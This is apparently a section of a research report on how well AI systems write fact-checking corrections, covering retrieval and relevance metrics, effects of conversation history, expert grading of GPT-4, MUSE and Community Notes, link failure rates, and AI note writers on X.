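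*Ragas* also scores the retrieved documents. A language model picks out the sentences needed to answer the question, and the program divides the number of these by the total, as *QuIM-RAG* (2025) explains. A 50-sentence census release with the decisive figure in one sentence would score 2%. Such a low score is reasonable if the aim is to keep the model's input short, but a fact-checker would still want the release.

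*ARES* (2023) replaces these calculations with three language models, each tailored to judge one thing: the relevance of the documents, the relevance of the answer, or the answer's faithfulness to the documents. In its developers' tests, it was on average 59.3 percentage points more accurate than *Ragas* at judging the relevance of documents and 14.4 points more accurate at judging the relevance of answers.

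### Irrelevant pages

There is much less evidence on what takes models off the point than on factual errors. AA-Omniscience alone tests each model on thousands of questions with fixed answers. Studies of distraction are smaller, few look at corrections, and most measure how much distraction reduces accuracy or general quality rather than relevance.

Irrelevant retrieved documents can plausibly take a model off the point, but the size of the effect is unknown. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a survey of systems that write from retrieved documents, irrelevant documents often make answers less faithful and less relevant. Zhou and colleagues likewise state that pages of low relevance increase hallucinations, and MUSE discards such pages before it writes. But their supplement only illustrates this with examples from GPT-4 and gives no rate. They tested versions of MUSE without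 retrieval and without image analysis, but none that kept retrieval and dropped only the relevance filter.

To set MUSE's relevance filter, Zhou and colleagues labelled 100 search results by hand and chose similarity thresholds that let no irrelevant page through. Thresholds this strict may well throw out useful pages. They also can't separate a true page from a false one on the same subject, so MUSE checks the publisher's record separately.

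### Earlier turns in a conversation

Chatbots usually feed the whole conversation, including the model's own answers, back into the model with each new question. *KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects 13 models, using 801 questions on medicine, finance and law. Each model answered every question once with no prior conversation and once at the end of a conversation of two to five questions.

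An LLM judge then compared the statements in the final answer with a reference answer containing the essential facts. It labelled each statement as supported, contradicted or neither. Precision is the share of statements that the reference supports, recall is the share of essential facts that the answer covers, and factual F1 combines the two. Unlike FActScore, this method counts a true statement about something else against the answer, because the reference doesn't support it.

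In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the question on its own and the second is for the same question at the end of a conversation. The "neither" column is calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Factual F1 | Statements supported | Statements contradicted | Neither | Tokens per correct fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.0% → 28.1% | 32.2% → 29.2% | 3.5% → 3.6% | 64.3% → 67.3% | 226 → 255 |
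| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.2% → 27.9% | 24.3% → 24.1% | 3.4% → 3.3% | 72.3% → 72.6% | 280 → 303 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.3% → 19.5% | 21.0% → 15.8% | 3.9% → 4.0% | 75.1% → 80.2% | 339 → 444 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 24.3% → 20.3% | 22.9% → 17.8% | 3.5% → 3.4% | 73.6% → 78.9% | 356 → 487 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4% → 18.7% | 20.6% → 19.1% | 12.0% → 7.1% | 67.4% → 73.8% | 404 → 474 |

Factual F1 fell in 12 of the 13 models, and the fall was statistically significant in nine. Chen and colleagues describe this as a loss of factual capability, but dilution by statements that the reference neither supports nor contradicts seems to explain more of it than error does. The share of such statements grew in 12 of the 13 models, including DeepSeek-V3. That model had the largest fall in F1, although the reference contradicted almost the same share of its statements as before. Eight models covered more of the essential facts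 in conversation than when asked directly. A separate score for contradicted facts and statements got worse in 11 models, but significantly in only three.

Not all of the extra statements were off the point, since a useful detail missing from the reference would also count as "neither". The scores also depend on the judge. GPT-4o's F1 on single questions was 38% when it judged itself, instead of 29%, though scores still fell in conversation. Most of these models are old, and the newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost only about a third of a point, so the problem may be small in the best current models.

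Chen and colleagues then tried to find out what in the conversation made the answers worse. A longer history made Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, wordier but only slightly less factual. For 100 finance questions, they replaced its earlier answers with correct ones prepared by hand. The model then did better than when it got the final question alone, so earlier turns can help if their content is correct.

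Another experiment used 85 questions that GPT-4o had answered without errors and rewrote only the turn before. A correct but unrelated turn did the least harm, an incorrect and unrelated one did more, and an incorrect turn on the same subject did by far the most. Because the questions were chosen for their error-free answers, almost any change was likely to make GPT-4o's answers look worse, but that doesn't explain the differences between the three kinds of turn.

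This result complicates the case against irrelevant text. For someone checking a rumour, the most dangerous search result is probably another page repeating it, and a similarity filter would rank that page near the top. Including earlier conversation in the search can also make the results less useful. When Chen and colleagues let Qwen 2.5 7B retrieve documents at every turn, its factual F1 was 41.0% when the search used only the current question and 37.8% when it also used the previous conversation.

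Chen and colleagues tested topic drift by putting an unrelated question first. Before a single question, this made almost no difference to Qwen 2.5 7B. Before a longer conversation, it raised both factual F1, from 17.7% to 20.5%, and the hallucination score, from 3.8% to 4.8%. They suggest that the interruption made the model less cautious, so it produced more claims, both true and false. That is a guess about one small model, and the experiment is too narrow to show how a current chatbot handles a change of subject.

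### Models and their own earlier answers

Huang and colleagues studied real conversations, in which people change their minds and switch subjects. In one, a user asked for code to analyse data with a method called UMAP, then later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model carried over a UMAP-specific setting from its earlier answer, which introduced a bug, but it wrote correct code when that answer was left out of its context.

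Claude Haiku 4.5 examined 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 conversations and found material wrongly carried over from earlier answers in 104 replies (14.3%) and in 39.3% of the conversations. The most common error was following an earlier answer instead of the user's latest request. For example, when a user asked another model, Qwen3-4B, to reflect on some code, it wrote a new version of the code. A similarity score could easily miss this failure because the reply and the request share a subject.

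Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier answers with unrelated filler of the same length and had GPT-5.2 reply again. In the three most common categories, all the flagged faults disappeared. They conclude that the content of the earlier answers, and not just the length of the conversation, caused the faults. The conclusion is probably right, but the test was almost certain to give this result, because a model can't carry over a false fact from an answer that has been removed.

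Their comparisons of different conversation histories are better evidence. Replacing each earlier answer with a one-sentence summary often gave better replies than keeping the full text, according to the GPT-5 judge. Keeping the user's messages but dropping the answers lowered quality slightly and left the replies about equally on topic. Removing the entire history made replies much worse. About 36% of the later messages made sense on their own, and the rest depended on something said before.

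A person who doubts a chatbot's verdict on a post is better off asking again in a new conversation than arguing in the old one. If GPT-4 had denied the Ohio fire in its first answer, that denial would have been part of the text it used to produce every later answer. Errors of this kind, which are wrong but on topic, did the most damage in the experiment with GPT-4o.

### Length and padding

A long text isn't necessarily less relevant than a short one. Lei and colleagues found that models wrote much more before their final answers to open-ended questions than to yes/no ones, while the similarity of that text to the question changed much less. This is weak evidence that the extra text was useful, because a paragraph that makes the same relevant point three times is as similar to the question as one that makes it once. The texts were also mostly workings for test questions, where length often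 serves a purpose that it wouldn't in a short public note.

The number of tokens per correct fact is a more direct measure of padding. On single questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor Gemini 3.1 Pro each covered about 57% of the essential facts in *KnowMT-Bench*, but the older model used 674 tokens per correct fact, more than twice the newer one's 280. In conversation, 12 of the 13 models used more tokens per correct fact than they did on single questions.

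One reason models go off the point may be that they repeat themselves. Huang and colleagues found that models shown their full earlier answers tended to go over them again instead of addressing the new message. Replacing those answers with one-sentence summaries cut the median reply length by roughly a quarter.

Graders may not penalise padding, and some may reward it. Chen and colleagues list verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers, among the faults that their automatic judge may still have. They checked the judge against human labels, but only on whether individual statements were supported, not on whether it favoured long answers. MUSE's mean score of 8.7 out of 10 on the fact-checkers' relevance scale shows that its replies usually addressed the main point, but the advice to verify claims before sharing them could have appeared in every reply without lowering that score. Measuring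 tokens per correct fact would expose such padding, but this requires a list of the essential facts, which nobody has written yet when a story is breaking.

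## What did fact-checkers find when they graded AI corrections?

Zhou and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4, MUSE and Community Notes is probably the most detailed expert grading of AI corrections so far. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its failure rates are out of date. But Zhou and colleagues later repeated one of the checks with GPT-5.5, and fact-checkers have since graded other AI systems.

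### The posts, the replies and the graders

The sample was 232 posts from X that volunteers had written notes on by February 2023. A third (77) included images. No fact-check was online for 195 of the posts, so a program that searches the web could not score well on those by summarising one.

The graders saw replies from four sources:

- GPT-4 alone, which could neither search the web nor see images.
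- MUSE, which gave the same GPT-4 web pages and descriptions of the images.
- A Community Note of high helpfulness, meaning one that scored at least 0.35 in the system's own ratings.
- A Community Note of average helpfulness, with a score between 0.05 and 0.25.

X's suggested cut-off for a helpful note is 0.4, so the high-helpfulness group probably includes some notes that the public never saw. The median note came 14 hours after the post. Zhou and colleagues let MUSE read only pages published at least half an hour before the note it was compared with, so it did not benefit from later reporting. It scored just as well when it could read only pages published before the post.

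Zhou and colleagues recruited ten graders through Hacks/Hackers, a journalism organisation. Four had one to three years' experience of fact-checking or journalism, four had between four and nine, and two had more. Each graded the replies to 26 or 27 posts, with the replies in random order and no indication of where they came from. They could search the web but not consult a chatbot. The two AI sources were probably harder to tell apart than AI and human replies. GPT-4 alone was MUSE without its other steps, so their replies were similar in style, while volunteers' notes had typing errors and styles of their own.

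The graders judged each reply on 13 dimensions and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10. The last column shows how well two graders of the same post agreed, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement).

| Dimension | What the graders judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitness | Is it clear where and why the post is wrong? | 0.34 |
| Correct identification | Does the reply find a real fault without misjudging anything? | 0.39 |
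| Comprehensiveness | How many of the post's faults does it find? | 0.46 |
| Accuracy of explanation | Are the reasons it gives correct? | 0.40 |
| Informativeness | Does it give enough context to understand the fault? | 0.50 |
| Relevance | Does it address the post's key point? | 0.41 |
| Factuality | Is the text true, verifiable and complete enough not to mislead? | 0.39 |
| Fluency | Does it have mistakes in English? | 0.02 |
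| Coherence | Do the sentences follow logically? | 0.28 |
| Toxicity | Is it rude, provoking or biased? | not applicable |
| Reachability of links | Does the link open a page? | 0.79 |
| Relevance of links | Is the page relevant to the reply? | 0.02 |
| Credibility of links | Are the page and its publisher trustworthy? | 0.31 |
| *Overall quality* | *All of the above* | *0.51* |

### Equal fluency, unequal accuracy

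GPT-4 on its own wrote English as clean as MUSE's, so the quality of the prose didn't show which system was more accurate. The graders rated GPT-4's text completely factual in only 45% of cases, compared with 74% for MUSE. GPT-4's replies were also less relevant to the posts.

GPT-4 fell short of the top factuality grade 55% of the time and MUSE 26% of the time. These figures don't measure how often replies contained a false statement, because the top grade also rules out opinions, cherry-picking and missing context. The next grade down is for text that is "barely misleading". A strict grader could have marked MUSE down for advising readers to verify claims before sharing them, since that is an opinion.

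GPT-4 alone also had a very hard task, because 207 of the 232 posts were written after its main training data ended. It also couldn't see the images in 77 posts, though the graders' instructions say that understanding a post's images may be necessary to catch its key point. The images don't explain the whole gap, because MUSE's overall quality was still at least 21% higher on text-only posts. The 45% fairly represents a chatbot that answers questions about recent news without searching, but MUSE's 74% is a better guide to what GPT-4 could do with the facts in front of it.

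Overall, MUSE averaged 8.1 out of 10, compared with 6.3 for the high-helpfulness notes, 5.9 for GPT-4 alone and 5.2 for the average notes. GPT-4's scores also varied the most, with a standard deviation of 2.7 against 2.0 for MUSE. That would be consistent with a model that does well on claims it has information about and badly on the rest. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 did 5% worse on liberal misinformation than on conservative misinformation, but only ten of the posts were liberal, too few to conclude anything.

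Zhou and colleagues also looked at which dimensions were associated with a high overall score. Among replies that scored six or less, the better ones had correct verdicts and explanations, factual and polite text, and relevant links. Among higher-scoring replies, finding every fault in the post and being explicit, fluent and coherent also mattered. The graders seem to have treated accuracy as a minimum and rewarded polish only in replies that met it.

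### Verdicts and explanations

MUSE identified faults more explicitly than GPT-4 alone and made fewer mistakes about which claims were accurate. It also found more of the faults in each post, and its explanations were more accurate and informative. It beat both groups of human notes on the same five measures. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00002).

The questionnaire may have understated GPT-4's problem. Fact-checkers answered the questions about comprehensiveness and explanations only if a reply had correctly identified at least one fault. They would have skipped those questions for a reply that got the verdict backwards, such as GPT-4's denial of the Ohio fire. Unless Zhou and colleagues counted skipped questions as failures, the comparison left out more of GPT-4's worst explanations than the other system's, because GPT-4 gave more wrong verdicts.

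The test for a correct verdict was also lenient. A reply earned the top mark if it found one real fault, even a minor one, and misjudged nothing else. A reply to the Ohio post that corrected only the town's name would have passed, though it would have lost marks for comprehensiveness and relevance.

Only about seven of the posts (3%) were fully accurate, so the sample can't show how often these systems object to true ones. About 46% were inaccurate or misleading, and 48% mixed accurate claims with inaccurate or misleading ones. A system that wrongly objected to one accurate post in ten would make less than one such error in this sample, but about 12 if half of the 232 posts were accurate. Half is a realistic share. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that when users asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, to verify posts, it judged 51.4% of them true, excluding those on which it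 gave no clear verdict.

### References that fail

The graders found that 49% of GPT-4's links were dead. Of the 51% that opened, 76% were relevant to the reply, so 39% of all its links (0.51 × 0.76) were live and relevant.

Without search, 70% of GPT-5.5's links were reachable, and 81% of those were judged relevant. This means 57% of all its links (0.70 × 0.81) were both reachable and relevant, and the other 43% failed.

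| Of every 100 links | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 49 | 30 |
| Live but irrelevant | 12 | 13 |
| Live and relevant | 39 | 57 |

All of the improvement is in the number of dead links. The share that opened but led to an irrelevant page hardly changed.

With 43% of links failing, most replies have a mix of good and bad references. If a reply has three links and they fail independently, the chance that at least one is good is 92%, but the chance that all three are is only 18%. In practice failures probably cluster, because a model that has little information about a story will have trouble producing a link to any real page about it.

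The comparison between the two models is rough because people judged the relevance of GPT-4's links and a program judged GPT-5.5's. The program's similarity cut-off matched the experts' labels with an F1 score of 0.86, but this is weak evidence that the program can recognise an irrelevant page. If 76% of the labels were "relevant", as they were for GPT-4's links, a rule that labelled every page relevant would also score 0.86, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 1.

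The experts' labels are also shaky. Pairs of graders agreed on a link's relevance 81% of the time, but two people who each passed 89% of links at random would agree about 80% of the time, which is why kappa is only 0.02. Zhou and colleagues correctly note that kappa underestimates agreement when nearly all the answers are the same, but there is still no sign that two graders would have picked out the same links as irrelevant. The finding that 30% of links were dead is the more reliable part of the GPT-5.5 result.

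Some of those dead links were probably real pages once, since the posts in the original sample date from early 2023 or before. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) measures dead and invented links separately for models that can search the web and for "deep research" agents, which search at length before they write a report. On general questions, between 5.4% and 18.5% of their links were dead, and between 3.0% and 13.3% were invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent had the highest rates of both. OpenAI's agent had 10.1% dead links but only 3.5% invented ones, so most of its dead links probably worked once.

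GPT-5.5's rate is well above that range, as expected for a model that has to write addresses from memory. A model that has a list of pages to copy from rarely invents an address. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) gave models the evidence for 1,227 claims and had them write full fact-checking articles. With a single prompt, only 2.3% of the addresses that GPT-4o-mini cited were not on the list it was given.

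Even a low rate of dead links can leave several in an answer that has many links. In a larger test in the 2026 study of reference hallucinations, GPT-5.1 gave an average of 46 links per question, and 8.5% of them were dead, or about four per answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 11 links, and 4.2% were dead, or about one for every two answers.

The GPT-5.5 test covered only references, so it doesn't show that 43% of the model's corrections are false or that its text is no better than GPT-4's. But GPT-5.5 had an advantage that it wouldn't have with breaking news. Its training data probably covers the events in posts from 2023 or earlier, and may include the posts themselves and their Community Notes. GPT-4 was much less likely to have this advantage, because at most about a tenth of the posts were old enough to be in its training data. MUSE's average score stayed at 8.1 when Zhou and colleagues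 removed those posts.

### How much weight the grades can bear

Agreement between graders was modest, with kappas of 0.28 to 0.51 on most dimensions. These were calculated from only 35 posts, seven shared by each of the five pairs of graders. Only one person graded each of the other 197 posts. Agreement was almost the same for factuality (0.39) as for relevance (0.41), so neither is clearly the more subjective judgement.

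This affects the absolute figures more than the ranking. A harsh grader was harsh on every reply to a post, whatever its source, and random disagreement largely averages out over 232 posts. It is therefore safe to conclude that MUSE's text was more factual than GPT-4's, but much less safe to assume that another group of fact-checkers would also call 74% of MUSE's replies completely factual.

Other experts also had difficulty agreeing in *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news, even when they checked one claim at a time. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement much like kappa, was only 0.39.

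Experts also miss errors. In *NewsBench*, a fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that an LLM judge had marked false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One text stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Graders can easily miss an error like that in a reply they find plausible, so for every source in Zhou and colleagues' study, the true share of completely factual replies may be lower than the graders' figures.

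### The failure rate of human notes

The graders rated 41% of the volunteer-written Community Notes as less than completely factual, compared with 26% of MUSE's corrections and 55% of those from GPT-4 alone. Even the high-helpfulness notes scored only 0.4 points higher than GPT-4 on overall quality, although their writers could look things up and GPT-4 could not.

Human notes did far better in a different study. PatientEngagementHIT's *Community Notes effectively targets medical misinformation on X* reports that an infectious disease physician and a virologist helped researchers evaluate a random selection of notes about COVID-19 vaccination, and 97.5% were accurate. Part of the gap may come from the subject, since volunteers writing about vaccines can draw on a great deal of published research, but the main reason is probably the grading standard. A note that gives the CDC's 16-fold risk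 of myocarditis without mentioning how rare the condition is would be accurate, but not completely factual under Zhou and colleagues' rules. A fair comparison of AI and human corrections needs figures from the same graders and the same scale.

Helpfulness ratings also don't measure accuracy. *Beyond the Crowd*, which analyses 1,200 health notes, found that the people who vote on notes often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. Their votes still agree with expert judgment to some extent. Zhou and colleagues' experts gave high-helpfulness notes 6.3 and average ones 5.2 without knowing which were which.

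Zhou and colleagues report that MUSE's references were more credible than those in human notes. This is partly because MUSE cites only publishers that a ratings website considers factual and not strongly biased, and the graders' definition of credibility uses almost the same criteria. Volunteers who write notes can link to any page that settles the matter, including the post or satirical website where a rumour started.

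### Later gradings by fact-checkers

More recent studies mostly compare verdicts and don't grade the written correction. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims. Each model had to predict which of six labels the fact-checking site PolitiFact had given each claim. A model could pick the right label and still give false reasons for it.

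Renault and colleagues compared chatbots' verdicts on real posts with those of fact-checkers. In an early version of *@Grok Is This True?*, which covered 100 posts, fact-checkers agreed with Grok's replies on X 54.5% of the time, with Perplexity's 57.7% of the time, and with each other 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren report that in a newer version, with 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

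The gap between Grok and the fact-checkers therefore shrank from 9.5 points to 1.4, but more than half of the change came from the fact-checkers agreeing less with each other. Grok's 57.9% is an agreement rate, so it doesn't mean that Grok was wrong in the other 42% of cases. By that logic, the fact-checkers would be wrong almost as often. The result suggests that another fact-checker would have agreed with the others about as often as Grok did. However, two people who disagree about a borderline post may both have good reasons, and agreement rates don't show whether Grok's disagreements were of that kind or were mistakes.

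*Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* introduced QRAFT, a system in which one AI agent plans an article, another writes it and a third edits it. The researchers compared it with a single prompt to GPT-4o-mini and with Storm, an existing system for writing Wikipedia-like articles. Professional fact-checkers rated the AI articles and the published human articles for 12 claims about climate change, without knowing which was which. Scores are out of 5.

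| Article by | Publishability | Presentation of evidence | Relevance | Importance of the check | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 4.83 | 4.79 | 5.00 | 3.25 | 4.66 |
| QRAFT | 3.25 | 3.45 | 4.47 | 3.75 | 4.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.16 | 3.62 | 4.41 | 2.83 | 3.91 |
| Storm | 2.00 | 3.29 | 3.75 | 3.41 | 3.50 |

The AI systems were given the correct verdict and the evidence, so they were unlikely to fail the way GPT-4 did over the Ohio fire. They still presented the evidence much worse than people did. One QRAFT article about the claim that the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is natural gave a relevant figure, the amount that comes from burning fossil fuels, but never explained how it counted against the claim. QRAFT also sometimes stated things as plain fact that were true only in a particular context. The fact-checkers complained about details that had no bearing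 on whether the claim was true, and about repetition when several sources gave the same information.

Greater factual precision hardly made the articles more publishable. On the full set of 1,227 claims, QRAFT had a FActScore of 0.83, measured against the human articles, and GPT-4o-mini had 0.74, but the experts' publishability ratings for the two differed by only 0.09 points. An LLM judge also missed the main weakness, the presentation of evidence. It gave QRAFT 4.56 on this measure and the experts gave it 3.45, though the judge was rating the larger set.

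Twelve claims on one subject are a small sample, and GPT-4o-mini was a cheap model even in 2024, so a current model would very likely score higher. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which sets article writing as a task for competing research teams, repeats that AI articles lag well behind human ones, but it relies on the same team's earlier evaluation. The fact-checkers said that a complete draft from QRAFT saved them little time and was useful mainly for ideas about structure. This objection might still apply to a better model, because they would check every argument in an AI draft against its sources before publishing it.

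## How do AI-written corrections fare on a live platform?

The fact-checkers in those gradings worked through a list of questions about each reply. On X, volunteers choose which notes to rate, and a formula determines from their ratings whether the public sees a note. Since September 2025, X has also let approved programs propose notes. These notes are labeled as AI-written, and only people can rate them.

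### How X decides which notes to show

A rater can call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which X counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. X's program then looks for the set of numbers that best reproduces all the ratings at once. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula for the rating it expects from rater *u* on note *n*:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

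Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and $i_u$ is how generous this rater is compared with others. $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the program infers from the ratings themselves. In practice the scale closely matches the political left-right spectrum. X uses the remaining term, $i_n$, as the note's helpfulness score.

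Suppose two groups of raters with opposite viewpoints would each give an average note 0.5. If one group gives a note 1 and the other gives it 0, the viewpoint term can account for the whole difference (+0.5 for one group, −0.5 for the other), so the note's score stays near 0. If both groups give it 1, the viewpoint term can't account for the higher ratings, so the note's score rises towards 0.5.

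X generally shows a note once its score reaches 0.40, provided that the note's own viewpoint isn't extreme. The program also pulls every score towards zero, and the pull is stronger when few people have rated the note. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, works out the effect as roughly

$$i_n=\bar r\cdot\frac{k}{k+8.97}$$

where *k* is the number of ratings and $\bar r$ is the average amount by which they exceed what the raters' generosity and viewpoints would predict. A note with 10 ratings needs an average of 0.76 to reach the cut-off, while a note with 50 needs only 0.47. This makes it harder for a few friends to vote a note through, but it also holds back good notes that few people rate. Laprevotte puts the share of notes that X shows at 9%, and the average delay after the post at 26 hours.

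The formula measures agreement between people who usually differ, not whether a note is true. Such agreement is good evidence that a note is acceptable to both sides, and some evidence that it is accurate, since people look harder for faults in notes they dislike. But a false note that both sides find plausible gets the same score as a true one.

A true note can also fail to appear. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts claimed that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, reports that none of the roughly fifty notes correcting this plainly false claim appeared, because raters couldn't agree on checkable facts. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that X had failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims it examined about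 the US midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Disagreement among raters may not explain all of these failures, since some posts may never have received a note.

### An AI writer in competition with people

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It worked in four steps:

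1. Grok-4-fast, a model that can search both the web and X, looked up the post, its author and the top comments. It then collected pages that supported or refuted the post and described each one briefly.
2. GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note. It could decline because the post didn't need one or because the evidence was too weak, and its instructions were to decline if unsure.
3. GPT-5-mini wrote a note of under 280 characters with at least one link.
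4. Software checked the note's length, whether its link was valid, and whether the text was likely to strike raters as opinion.

The prompt for the third step includes Grok's descriptions of the pages, not the pages themselves. A note can therefore repeat an error in a description, and none of the final checks compares the note with the page.

The program declined 29.0% of posts as not needing a note and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. Some of these refusals were mistakes by the raters' standard, since X showed a human-written note on 7.8% of the first group and 12.2% of the second. The missing evidence often existed, at least in the volunteers' view. They wrote notes on 94% of the sports posts declined for lack of evidence, and on 73% of such posts about AI-generated content.

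The program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones, but human writers had a head start. They could write a note as soon as they saw a post, while X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it. On the 814 posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22. By Laprevotte's formula, a note with 51 ratings needs an average of 0.47 to reach the cut-off, while one with 22 needs 0.56.

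Li and Bakker dealt with this in two ways. First, they analysed individual ratings instead of final scores, using a statistical model that accounted for each rater's viewpoint and habits. Raters in the political centre rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, 90% of neutral raters judged an AI note "helpful", compared with 77% for a human note. The figures were 80% and 68% for left-leaning raters, and 73% and 67% for right-leaning ones.

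The advantage of AI notes shrinks towards both political extremes, and faster on the right. Based on the published coefficients, it reaches zero for raters with a viewpoint score of about 0.55, where any score above 0.15 counts as right-leaning. AI notes were therefore more popular with the average right-leaning rater, but probably not with those furthest to the right.

In their other analysis, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71.0% of the comparisons were ties. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%.

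This modest preference did not clearly make AI notes more likely to appear:

| Notes compared | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| All notes in the study | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Notes written within an hour of each other on the same post | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| All notes on a post, scored only by people who rated every one | 2.4% | 1.9% |

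Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. The last row's rates are low because each note received only about eight ratings. Once the comparison accounts for timing, people lose their clear lead, but the AI writer doesn't gain one.

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street Institute, is much more favorable to AI. Between September 2025 and March 2026, X showed 18.0% of the 31,464 notes by 24 AI writers, compared with 8.9% of human notes. However, the human notes include everything volunteers wrote, including many warnings about cryptocurrency spam, whereas the AI writers chose from posts that users had already flagged. Li and Bakker's comparison is better evidence of who writes better notes because it uses the same posts for both.

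### What raters praised and criticised

Raters can tick tags to explain their ratings. They can tick tags for praise if they rate a note helpful or somewhat helpful, and tags for criticism if they rate it not helpful or somewhat helpful. The table gives Li and Bakker's averages for posts that had both kinds of note.

| Tag | Share of which ratings | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the claim | Favourable or mixed | 69.0% | 68.3% |
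| Good sources | Favourable or mixed | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | Favourable or mixed | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Missing key points | Unfavourable or mixed | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| Note not needed | Unfavourable or mixed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Incorrect | Unfavourable or mixed | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Opinion or speculation | Unfavourable or mixed | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | Unfavourable or mixed | 21.8% | 26.5% |
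| Irrelevant sources | Unfavourable or mixed | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Argumentative or biased | Unfavourable or mixed | 15.4% | 22.3% |

The 24.0% applies only to unfavourable and mixed ratings, so it is not the share of AI notes that were wrong. Those ratings made up 24% of all ratings in the study. If the same proportion of a note's ratings are unfavourable or mixed, and raters tick "incorrect" on 24% of those, the tag appears on about 6% of all its ratings. The tag is also only a rater's opinion. A rater may tick it on a true note that damages their own side, or fail to tick it on a well-written note with a false date.

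When raters gave an unfavourable rating, they chose "incorrect" and "irrelevant sources" about as often for AI notes as for human notes, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. But AI notes received a smaller proportion of unfavourable ratings, so as a share of all ratings, both complaints were probably less common for AI notes.

The AI notes' clearest advantages were in sourcing and tone. The sourcing figures are consistent with the raters' praise. AI notes cited Reuters in 7.7% of cases, compared with 1.6% for human notes, and human notes linked far more often to other posts on X.

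### Corrections that nobody needed

The AI notes did worst on "note not needed". Li and Bakker say that raters often ticked it when the program had interpreted a post too literally and corrected a joke, satire or a personal opinion. This happened even though the program's first step checked for signs of a parody account and used the comments to see how other people had taken the post. In the second step, the model had instructions to decline if a post was a joke and readers seemed to understand it as one.

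R Street Institute found the same weakness in AI writers generally. Raters who marked an AI note as not helpful ticked "not needed" 50.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for human notes. They ticked it 277,282 times on AI notes, about 16% of the 1.72 million ratings those notes received.

Two AI notes were accurate but irrelevant. One explained where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke about pop culture and had nothing to correct. The other said that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about the discussion there.

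X's rules may make this worse. Volunteers can attach a note to an accurate post to add context, and 17.6% of human notes did so in R Street's data. An AI writer can submit a note only if it classifies the post as misleading, so it can't add context to an accurate post without mislabelling it.

The tags don't show how much of the gap comes from literal readings. Most human notes came first, so some raters may have found the AI note unnecessary because another note already made the point. Others may have ticked "not needed" to protect a post they agreed with. Raters also accuse AI notes of bias less often, so other complaints can make up a larger share of the complaints about them.

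Among the notes that R Street classed as satire and jokes, X showed 25.9% of those written by AI and 6.6% of those written by humans. R Street sorted notes by keywords in the notes themselves, so this category probably consists largely of notes telling readers that a post is satire. A note that missed the joke would be unlikely to contain such a keyword, so the higher rate may not mean that AI writers are good with humour.

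### X's own AI writer

In well under a year, AI writers went from a novelty to producing just over half of visible Community Notes. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) found that a bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle published 1,143 notes between 1 September and mid-November 2025, more than any human contributor. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to the news site Indicator. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) found that X itself runs the six dominant AI writers, so Indicator's description of the people behind AI writers as a small group of hobbyists and researchers was at best incomplete.

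*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, September 2026) describes X's own AI system, the Community Writer, which uses several accounts and submits notes under the same rules as outside AI writers. X's team reports that in four weeks of June 2026 the system wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using only 22% of raters' ratings.

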